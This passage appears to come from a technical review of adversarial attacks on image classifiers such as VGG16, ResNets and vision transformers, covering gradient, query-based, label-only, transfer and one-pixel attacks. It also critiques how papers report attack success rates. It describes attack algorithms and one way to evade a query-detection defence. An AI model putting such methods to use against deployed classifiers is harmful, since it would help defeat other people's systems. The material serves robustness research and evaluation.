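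distance to class k ≈ |f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖.

DeepFool moves to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recalculates the estimates from there, and repeats until the label changes. The nearest class may not have the second-highest score. If "cat" trails "dog" by 2 and the gradient difference has length 4, the estimated distance is 0.5. If "ship" trails "dog" by 3 but the gradient difference has length 10, the estimated distance is only 0.3. The search tends to end exactly on a boundary, so DeepFool finally multiplies the whole change by 1.02 to cross it.

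Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks, with error rates of 11.5% and 22.6%. The average DeepFool change was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length for the first network and 3.0% for the second, compared with 12% and 13% for FGSM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, because they ran it with one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. FGSM also changes every value by the full ε, which makes the ℓ2 length as large as it can be for that ℓ∞ size. The older search by Szegedy and colleagues produced changes of 2.4% and 3.9%, but took more than 50 seconds per image on the first network, compared with about one second for DeepFool.

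At each step, DeepFool moves toward the decision boundary that appears nearest, so it may miss a closer one. Its distances are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum distances.

### The smallest change: Carlini–Wagner

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search for a small change into a single quantity to minimise. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

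‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0 ).

Z_i is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. If "dog" has the highest score at 9 and the target "ship" has 4, then f = 5. f falls to zero once the score for "ship" reaches the highest score among the other classes. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the image towards the target class.

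If the constant c is too small, the best solution leaves the image nearly unchanged and the attack fails. A c that is too large lets the attack succeed, but with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, they write the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w, which can be any number.

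Their use of raw scores matters. They compared seven versions of f, and the size of the resulting changes differed by a factor of three. The usual cross-entropy loss was among the worst. When a network is very confident, this loss is almost flat near the original image, so c has to be huge to get the search moving. The loss is much steeper near the boundary, where the same c leaves the size of the change with almost no influence on the search.

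They also round the finished image's pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, because their changes are small enough for rounding to undo some of them. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, they search for a version that does by adjusting individual values.

The attack needs a different method for the ℓ∞ norm, because penalising only the largest change affects one value at a time. It instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all changes are below it.

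Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network resembles a small VGG network, with four 3×3 convolutional layers in two pairs and pooling after each pair. Its clean accuracy is 80%. They attacked the first 1,000 test images and tried every wrong class as the target. The ℓ∞ results below include two older attacks, FGSM and iterative FGSM. The iterative version is essentially PGD without the random start. Carlini and Wagner let both older attacks use whatever ε was needed for each image.

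| Target class | Carlini–Wagner, average ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner, average ℓ∞ | Iterative FGSM, average ℓ∞ | FGSM success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 0.17 | 2.3 steps | 2.0 steps | 99% |
| Chosen at random | 0.33 | 3.3 steps | 3.6 steps | 51% |
| Hardest for each image | 0.51 | 4.8 steps | 5.9 steps | 1% |

The Carlini–Wagner attacks and iterative FGSM succeeded on every image, for every kind of target. Even the hardest wrong label needed an average ℓ∞ change well below the usual budget of 8 steps. (The averages in the first row are a little low, because the network already mislabelled about a fifth of the images, which therefore needed no change.)

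Anyone with the network can run it on the altered image and see the wrong label, so confirming a success doesn't require trusting the attack or its settings. Experiments of this kind therefore establish that adversarial examples exist close to nearly every image, but not that an outsider could find them. Every step of the search used gradients from the network itself, and the ℓ2 attack could take up to 200,000 steps for a single target.

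### Success rates and the size of the change

Carlini and Wagner also ran their own implementation of DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 network. Both attacks succeeded every time, but DeepFool's average ℓ2 change was 0.85, five times the Carlini–Wagner attack's 0.17. Under the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network would have looked much more robust to DeepFool than to the other attack.

An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a dog with one of a ship. A 100% success rate for DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner therefore means little without the size of the changes.

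In Podder and Ghosh's *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), DeepFool reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to about 1%. But the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the altered images match the originals, was only 2.6 decibels, equivalent to a typical change in each pixel of 74% of the full brightness range. No digit could be expected to remain recognizable after that much change, so the 1% accuracy shows that something went wrong with the attack and is not evidence that the network is fragile.

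Even when a search is run correctly, the distance it finds depends on how long it runs. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) used enough steps that adding more no longer reduced the changes. On 1,000 images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network had labelled correctly, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.42. The same changes had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.04, which is above 8/255. An attack limited to 8/255 could still fool the network, because the Carlini–Wagner attack was minimising ℓ2 length, which does not require spreading the change evenly.

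Random restarts can find adversarial examples even closer to the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack related to DeepFool that restarts from random points half as far from the original image as the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Why one step and many steps disagree

FGSM and iterative FGSM both use the network's gradients, but on Carlini and Wagner's network, FGSM succeeded 1% of the time for the hardest targets and iterative FGSM succeeded 100% of the time. The difference arises because FGSM moves the image in only one direction, which stops being useful once the gradient changes. A limit on the size of the perturbation does not explain it, since FGSM could use any ε.

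Suppose that only one input value affects the network's output. The loss rises until the value has increased by 3, then falls, and the network gives a wrong label only for increases from 2 to 5. FGSM with a budget of 8 increases the value by 8 in a single step, and the label there is correct. PGD with steps of 2, started at the original value, reaches an increase of 2 and then 4. At 4 the loss is falling, so the next step returns to 2. PGD then alternates between 2 and 4, both of which give the wrong label.

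FGSM and PGD find similar adversarial examples when the loss is nearly linear over the whole permitted set. Mądry and colleagues found that this is often the case for small budgets. At a budget of 8, the two methods give different results even on a network trained to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

An untargeted attack often needs only a rough direction, which is probably why FGSM still succeeded on 99% of images with the easiest target. So the older finding that a one-step attack fools ordinary networks on most images is correct, but resisting FGSM is very weak evidence that a network is robust.

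### Accuracy at different budgets

Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a larger budget can only add adversarial examples. Each image has a smallest change that makes the network mislabel it, which is zero if the network is already wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which that smallest change is larger than ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows.

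The distances from one run of a smallest-change attack give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. The average distance alone still sets an upper limit. On Carlini and Wagner's network, the average ℓ∞ change for the easiest target was 0.0092. If more than 29% of the images had needed a change over 8/255, they alone would have pushed the average above 0.0092, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 29%. It is probably close to zero, since the average change was below 8/255 even for the hardest targets.

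Measured accuracy under FGSM may rise as the budget ε grows, because FGSM tests only one point for each image, at the full distance allowed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool the network on some images even when ε was very large.

Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, measured three undefended CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at several budgets. They wanted to know whether replacing the final layers with fuzzy logic affects robustness, and these are the results for the unmodified networks:

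| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 79.37% | 32.94% | 20.60% | 10.94% |
| VGG-type network | 85.63% | 37.56% | 19.95% | 8.26% |
| ResNet18 | 82.52% | 39.68% | 26.60% | 13.65% |

Accuracy falls as the budget grows, and more than half of the loss occurs by a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. But these accuracy figures are almost certainly much too high. Shankar and colleagues set the step size to 1/35 of the budget and don't give the number of steps. With 20 steps, a pixel value could move only 57% of the budget from its starting point.

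Two of their other results also suggest that the attack was weak. At 2/255, Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy of all three networks slightly further. A working gradient attack should do better than Square Attack. On handwritten digits, their VGG-type network kept 98.20% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Mądry and colleagues had reduced an ordinary digit classifier to 6.4% accuracy with a single FGSM step at the same budget.

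The table's figures are still valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, and even these are far below clean accuracy. The table does not show that ResNet18 is more robust than the VGG-type network, because the 6.65-point gap at 8/255 could easily disappear under a stronger attack that brought both close to zero.

### VGG16 and a vision transformer

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) attacked VGG16 and ViT-B/16 in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which, unlike a convolutional network, cuts a picture into square patches and combines information from all of them at every layer.

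The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so the results are not CIFAR-10 figures. Both networks started from weights learned on ImageNet and had further training on CIFAR-100. VGG16 reached a clean accuracy of 77.00% and the transformer 86.64%. All attacks were untargeted, with a stated budget of 8/255, and the success rates count only images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack:

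| Attack | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 84% | 68% |
| PGD | 95% | 89% |
| DeepFool | 82% | 53% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% |

The PGD row shows that at least 95% of these images for VGG16, and 89% for the transformer, have an adversarial example within 8/255. The basic iterative method, also called iterative FGSM, had the same budget, so it must have failed to find existing adversarial examples for at least 11% of the images for VGG16 and 21% for the transformer.

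The transformer had lower rates in three of the four rows, but this is weak evidence that it is more robust. Capelli and colleagues don't report step sizes or numbers of steps, and a search that is long enough for one network may be too short for another. DeepFool's 53% is especially hard to interpret because DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, so a failure usually means that the search hit a limit. The 100% for Carlini–Wagner confirms that every image has an adversarial example at some distance, but without the sizes of the changes, we can't tell whether that distance is small.

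Capelli and colleagues also tested whether a network's confidence reveals an attack. They scored this from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation of normal and altered images). For VGG16, the highest class probability scored 0.96 against both DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but only 0.50 against PGD. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop just past the boundary, where two labels are nearly tied. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network ends up confident in the wrong answer. A filter that rejects uncertain predictions would therefore catch most attacks that make the smallest changes but miss the stronger ones.

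On CIFAR-10 itself, the undefended VGG16 in *Does simple trump complex?* falls from 89.24% accuracy to 0% at 8/255.

### Undefended networks that seem robust

Some experiments leave ordinary networks with a good deal of accuracy. Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues, in *Testing the limits* (2025), ran all four attacks on VGG11, an 11-layer relative of VGG16, after enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels. Its clean accuracy was only 50%, far below the 93% or so that other VGG networks reach. The results are averages over five runs:

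| Attack | Main settings | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 19% |
| PGD | ε = 0.1, 40 steps of 0.001 | 12% |
| DeepFool | up to 100 steps | 19% |
| Carlini–Wagner | up to 10 steps | 35% |

PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM despite having half the budget, as expected of an attack that corrects its direction. However, its steps added up to only 0.04, so it could not use its full budget of 0.1. Both budgets are also several times the usual 8/255 (about 0.031), which makes it seem even less plausible that the remaining accuracy reflects robustness.

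Zarras and colleagues credit VGG11's depth for its resistance to the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the number of steps is a much simpler explanation. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 10,000 steps for each value of c, and with only 10, the search may stop before it reaches a boundary. Zarras and colleagues list the fixed settings as a limitation and mention that tuning them could make the attacks more effective on VGG11. Podder and Ghosh had a similar result on handwritten digits, where a network kept 97.7% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner but only 1.35% under PGD. If both searches work properly and the changes are of similar size, no network can be robust to one attack and helpless against the other.

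Arithmetic alone can sometimes show that an attack has failed. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change every value by more than half of the full scale can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is right for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. No network can therefore have a robust accuracy above 10% at that budget, so an attack that leaves accuracy higher than this has failed.

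John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, used budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, which is just enough to turn every picture the same grey. The lowest accuracies they measured under PGD on CIFAR-10 were 23.20% for ResNet50, 17.60% for DenseNet121 and 14.35% for MobileNetV2. All three are above 10%, the highest accuracy possible when every picture is the same grey, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples.

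John and Behmanush's results for random noise suggest another fault. The mildest noise, with a magnitude of 0.001, reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 92.44% to 51.15%. A change that small is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale and should have almost no effect. The altered images may have been preprocessed differently from the clean ones. If so, part of the accuracy loss in every row of their tables was not caused by the attacks. They still recommend ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 as robust choices, but these measurements provide little support for either recommendation.

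## Attacks without access: queries, transferred images and single pixels

The attacks in the last section all use gradients calculated from the network's weights. An outsider usually doesn't have the weights, but can submit altered images to the target network and learn from its answers. An outsider can also use a different network to make adversarial examples that may transfer, meaning they also fool the target.

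### Square Attack

Some classifiers return a score for every class along with the label. An attacker can then tell whether a change helped even if the label stayed the same. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built a simple search on this feedback:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift the red, green and blue values up or down by the full ε, choosing at random for each colour.
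2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether all values in the square should be ε above or ε below the original.
3. Submit the image and subtract the highest score of any wrong class from the score of the true class.
4. Keep the square if this margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Suppose "dog" scores 6.1 and "cat" 5.0, a margin of 1.1. If a square changes the scores to 5.8 and 5.2, the margin falls to 0.6 and the attack keeps the square. If the next square raises the margin to 0.8, the attack discards it.

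The squares shrink as the search goes on. In the standard setting, they start at 5% of the image, or 7×7 pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture. They are down to 5×5 after 10 queries and to single pixels after 2,000.

Squares suit convolutional networks because the filters are also square. A 4×4 square covers a 3×3 filter, the only size VGG16 uses, at four positions, while a 2×8 strip of the same area never covers the whole filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the shape on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average, while changing squares with one sign per colour took 73. On VGG16 with batch normalisation, the median was a single query, so the attack's initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

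Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tested Square Attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 94.98% clean accuracy. They attacked all 9,498 test images the model classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries per image. They compared Square Attack with SimBA, an older attack that adds or subtracts one random direction at a time, and with their own method, RIBA.

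| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

The 100% success rates show that this network's robust accuracy on the test set is 0% at 8/255, and the attacks needed no access to the weights. A good black-box search can even do more damage than a poorly tuned gradient attack. For example, the PGD attack by Shankar and colleagues left a different ResNet18 with 26.60% accuracy at the same budget.

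RIBA needs fewer queries because it does more calculation between them. For each of the image's 3,072 values, it stores a mean and a spread from which it draws the next change to try. After each query, it trains a tiny network to predict how close a change would come to fooling the target. It then uses these predictions to adjust the means and spreads 120 times before submitting another image.

RIBA's lead over Square Attack may not hold in general. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the same kind of network as in the test, but ran the other attacks with their suggested settings. On ImageNet, RIBA needed a median of 79 queries against a vision transformer, compared with 102 for Square Attack. Against the convolutional network Inception-v3, RIBA needed 66, compared with 31 for Square Attack.

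Query attacks are this easy because ordinary networks are fragile. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, RIBA succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD.

### When the attacker sees only the label

If the target returns only a label, the attacker loses most of this feedback. A square that lowers the score for "dog" from 6.1 to 5.8 leaves the label at "dog", so the attacker learns almost nothing from it. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with a change large enough to produce a wrong label and then try to shrink it.

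RayS, for example, assigns each value in the image a direction, up or down. It then uses binary search to find the smallest step r that produces a wrong label when every value moves by r in its assigned direction. Next, it reverses the directions in one half of the image, measures r again and keeps the change if r fell. After both halves, it does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. The attack succeeds once r is within the budget.

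Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, compared RayS with two newer attacks. ADBA saves queries by comparing pairs of flips instead of measuring each distance precisely. Their own DPAttack starts from a blocky pattern based on the frequencies in the image, and flips whole blocks of that pattern. These are the success rates on 200 ImageNet images, for a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05:

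| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the scores means an attack needs more queries, but does not prevent it. At the highest limit, RayS needed a median of 263 queries and DPAttack 39. Square Attack, which sees the scores, needed a median of 11 against a ResNet-50 at the same limit, although on different images.

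The number of queries an attack needs is still falling. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an attack that fooled a ResNet-50 on every image with an average of 3.29 queries, compared with 244 for RayS. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. An attack can learn very little from so few answers, so it must be mostly worked out before the first query.

### Transfer from VGG16

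A pure transfer attack doesn't use the target model's outputs. Hsain and colleagues made adversarial images on VGG16 and tried them on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and on several classifiers that use hand-designed edge features. These features record the strength of edges in each direction in each small part of the picture. The table includes two of these edge-based classifiers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour rule that labels a picture by the three most similar training pictures.

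| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (source) | 0.98 | about 0.18 | about 0.01 |
| AlexNet | 0.90 | about 0.77 | about 0.83 |
| Support vector machine, edge features | 0.862 | 0.598 | 0.730 |
| Nearest neighbours, edge features | 0.716 | 0.597 | 0.652 |

PGD fooled VGG16 almost every time but did less damage than FGSM to AlexNet. It also did less damage than FGSM to the edge-based classifiers, in all 40 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's repeated steps exploit details specific to VGG16 that don't affect a different classifier.

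Hsain and colleagues attacked training images, so the accuracies in the first column are higher than on new pictures. On test images, VGG16 scored 89% and AlexNet 84%. The difference between training and test accuracy is much larger for the edge-based classifiers. With the basic feature settings, the support vector machine labelled 74% of its training images correctly, but only about 33% of held-out images. A classifier that has mostly memorised its training images may lose accuracy after almost any change to them, and Hsain and colleagues did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size. They also used only one source network and did not repeat their runs, so another copy of VGG16 might give different figures.

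The changes may also have been larger than stated. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at 8/255, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. For an image with values around half the full scale, changing every value by 8 steps should leave the similarity at about 0.998. Either the changes exceeded the budget or the 0.83 was not calculated from raw pixel values.

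Better evidence that plain iterative attacks transfer poorly comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, using 1,000 ImageNet-type images and a budget of 16/255. These are some of their success rates for images made on a ResNet-50:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
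|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| RAP | 99.9% | 87.8% | 23.8% |

With momentum, each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps, which smooths the path. RAP searches for a change that still works when a second change is added to counteract it. Both make the attack depend less on details of the source network, and RAP more than doubles the success rate of iterative FGSM on VGG16. A low transfer rate for basic PGD is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe.

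Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, took leaving out such details to an extreme. Their attack adds a filtered copy of the image to the image itself. A 3×3 filter for three colours has only 27 numbers to tune, too few to store much about any one network. On VGG-13, a filter tuned on Inception-v3 reached 86% of the success rate of one tuned on VGG-13 itself. On ResNet-50 the figure was 69%. However, the changes were fairly large, typically about 10% of the full brightness range.

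VGG networks have long been good sources for transfer attacks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, 2018) tested 306 source-target pairs among 18 ImageNet networks. Adversarial images made on VGG16 and VGG19 transferred best, while those made on most other networks mainly fooled members of the same family. VGG16's images often fooled Inception-v2, but Inception-v2's images did not transfer well to VGG. The researchers suggest this is because later networks grew out of VGG's plain convolutional design. Some of the tests allowed changes of up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, more than nine times 8/255, so the ranking of sources is more useful than the success rates.

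VGG16 is still the strongest source model in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which alters images through the internal representation of a generative model. Images made using VGG16 had an average success rate of 98.4% across convolutional networks and vision transformers, compared with 92.4% for ResNet-152 and 89.9% for ResNet-50. These results suggest that having a different architecture from the source model no longer gives much protection, although vision transformers resisted many older transfer attacks.

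### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits the number of pixels an attacker may change instead of the size of the change. The attack can give one pixel any colour but must leave the other 1,023 unchanged. It needs the model's class probabilities but not its gradients.

The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses at once. Each guess consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random guesses and runs for at most 100 rounds. In each round, it makes 400 new guesses by combining existing ones at random, and each new guess replaces its predecessor if it gives the target class a higher probability. For VGG16, the attack needed about 20,000 evaluations per image on average, roughly 300 times Square Attack's median on the ResNet-18.

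Su and colleagues tested VGG16 and two other convolutional networks, first on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle and then on the original test images:

| Network | Success rate, Kaggle images | Success rate, original test images |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The success rate on VGG16 fell by half, and several differences between the tests could have contributed. Kaggle's 300,000 test images include rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, some with random bad pixels, and the networks were less confident about them. The Kaggle test also included images that the networks had misclassified before the attack, which are probably closer to a decision boundary, while the later test used only correctly classified ones. Su and colleagues also modified the two other networks slightly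 and shortened the search for targeted attacks. The 31.40% is the better estimate for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and it does not support the paper's statement that one pixel is enough for most natural images.

The true share of vulnerable images could be higher than 31.40%, because a 32×32 picture allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes and the search tries only a tiny fraction of them. On the Kaggle images, random one-pixel changes fooled VGG16 only 15.57% of the time, so the quality of the search matters.

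One-pixel changes also exceed the usual limits. On VGG16, the average change was 145 steps per colour, compared with the usual limit of 8, and its ℓ2 length was about twice the usual 0.5. The attack can't work by adding up many small contributions, because it changes only three values. In the earlier linear example, with weights of 0.01, moving three values by 145 steps shifts the total by only 0.017, while moving all 3,072 values by 8 steps shifts it by 0.96. The vulnerable images probably lie close to a decision boundary or contain a pixel with unusually strong influence.

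Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and found that differential evolution remains the most common search method for one-pixel attacks. They also found gaps in the evidence on whether these attacks transfer between networks.

### Obstacles for an outsider

A limit on queries weakens some attacks much more than others. With 100 queries per image, the one-pixel search would barely begin, but Square Attack, which needed a median of 67 queries, would still have fooled the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on more than half of the images. Label-only attacks fall in between, with success rates of 25% to 66% in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

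The operator also has to recognise which queries belong to the same attack. A defence called Blacklight looks for many nearly identical images in a row. In tests on a vision transformer, it detected RayS and ADBA every time and the basic DPAttack in more than three quarters of cases. After Liu and colleagues added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight detected none of them, and the attack succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries.

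Unknown preprocessing is mainly a problem for transfer attacks, because the attacker has to guess how the target resizes or compresses a picture. A query attacker doesn't need to know, since every answer already includes the effect. In their comparison of 18 networks, Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial images could greatly reduce transfer, so they cropped or padded the images instead. One-pixel changes are probably even easier to disrupt. If the target averages each 2×2 block of pixels into one, a change of 145 steps shrinks to about 36.

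Simple transfer attacks succeed less often when the attacker does not know the target's architecture, as the AlexNet figures show, but the attacker may be able to identify it. Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could submit adversarial images made on several architectures and see which ones succeed, since images from most networks mainly fool networks in the same family.

A classifier built on VGG16's published weights is especially easy to imitate. In the same comparison, the transfer rate between VGG16 and VGG19 was close to 100% for iterative FGSM at the large perturbation budget of 0.3. Those two networks had learned the same 1,000 classes, so transfer to a VGG16 retrained for medical images could be lower.

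## How attack success rates are calculated and reported

For each image, a test records whether the network classified it correctly before the attack and under attack. Researchers summarise these records in at least three ways, two of which they call the "attack success rate".

### Three summaries of one test

One defended VGG16 from *Does simple trump complex?* has a clean accuracy of 72.81% and a robust accuracy of 33.24%. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that works out as:

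| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Right before the attack and under it | 3,324 |
| Right before the attack, wrong under it | 3,957 |
| Wrong before the attack | 2,719 |

Write A for clean accuracy and R for robust accuracy. The three summaries are

success rate over initially correct images = (A − R) / A = 3,957 / 7,281 = 54.3%

error over all images = 1 − R = 6,676 / 10,000 = 66.8%

accuracy lost = A − R = 39.6 percentage points.

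For untargeted attacks, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, call the 54.3% the "attack success rate". Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use that name for the 66.8%. The *AttackBench* rate is 27.2% even at a budget of zero, because it includes the network's ordinary mistakes.

A reader who knows the clean accuracy can convert a success rate S over initially correct images into robust accuracy:

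R = A × (1 − S).

For example, Capelli and colleagues report a 95% success rate for PGD on a VGG16 with 77.00% clean accuracy, so the attack left about 3.9% of all images correctly labelled. This conversion requires the clean accuracy, because a success rate of 54.3% means a robust accuracy of 33% for the VGG16 above but 43% for a network with 95% clean accuracy.

The success rate of a targeted attack can't be converted into the network's accuracy under attack. Dong and colleagues calculate this rate by dividing the number of images that receive the attacker's chosen label by the total number of images. If the attacker wanted "ship" and the network labeled a dog "horse", the attack counts as a failure even though the network was wrong.

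### A lower success rate on a worse network

Two entries on RobustBench show how the choice of summary can reverse a ranking. Both networks have defences, and the budget is 8/255:

| | Small 5-layer network | WideResNet-34-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 44.73% | 86.43% |
| Robust accuracy | 32.64% | 54.39% |
| Success rate over initially correct images | 27.0% | 37.1% |
| Accuracy lost | 12.1 points | 32.0 points |

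Under attack, the small network classifies 3,264 of 10,000 images correctly, compared with 5,439 for the WideResNet. The small network still has the lower attack success rate and the smaller drop in accuracy. Its accuracy drops less because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack.

A classifier that labels every image "cat" has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate against it is 0% because no attack can change its output.

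Robust accuracy is therefore the better number for comparing networks. The success rate over initially correct images works for comparing attacks on one network if every attack is tested on the same images. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) describes a comparison that broke this rule. DEEPSEC, a platform for testing attacks and defences, gave one attack a 39% success rate and a stronger one 16.3%. But the 39% was measured on only the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended network, while the 16.3% was measured on all 1,000. The first attack succeeded on about 52 images and the stronger one on 163.

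### Sampling error

Strong attacks are slow, so many researchers test only some of the images. For a measured share p of n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The VGG16's robust accuracy of 33.24% has a margin of error of 2.9 points when measured on 1,000 images (30.3% to 36.2%) and 0.9 points when measured on all 10,000 (32.3% to 34.2%). The 10,000 images are the entire test set, so the smaller margin applies to new images of the same kind. On 1,000 images, the attack success rate has a wider margin of 3.6 points because it is calculated from only the 728 or so images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

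A two-percentage-point difference in attack success rate between networks tested on separate sets of 1,000 images is weak evidence that one is more robust than the other. Testing both networks on the same images lets a researcher compare them image by image, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference.

The simple formula for the margin of error fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack fools the network on 100 of 100 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the success rate is certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range from 96.3% to 100%. For the 18 successes in 100 images that Krone and colleagues reported against an adversarially trained network, it gives a range from about 12% to 27%.

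These intervals account only for the choice of images. Many attacks also involve chance, so their results can differ from run to run. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing 1,000 new images for each run would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. DEEPSEC had reported no error bars. The intervals also don't account for adversarial examples that the attack failed to find. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and the interval around it may not contain the true value.

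The attack success rate also depends on which images the researchers attack. Schmidt and colleagues found that a network can be far more robust on its training images than on test images. A milder form of this problem arises when researchers use test results to pick the best round of training, since that round may have scored well partly by luck. *Does simple trump complex?* sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for such choices. John and Behmanush report the best of 60 rounds without saying which images they used to choose it.

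### Settings that change the result

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the size of the perturbation budget. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 keeps 71.10% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 but only 17.93% at 16/255. Both figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the usual test of robust accuracy.

A budget also needs a norm, because ε = 0.5 is an ordinary limit in ℓ2 but allows an all-grey picture in ℓ∞.

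An attack budget can mislead even when a paper gives the norm, because its meaning depends on the scale of the pixel values. Many programs subtract the average colour from each image and divide by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. If the code applies a budget of 8/255 after that step, the attacker can change each original pixel value by only about 2/255, which makes the network seem more robust than it is. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, avoid this by treating the rescaling as part of the network, so the budget applies to the original image.

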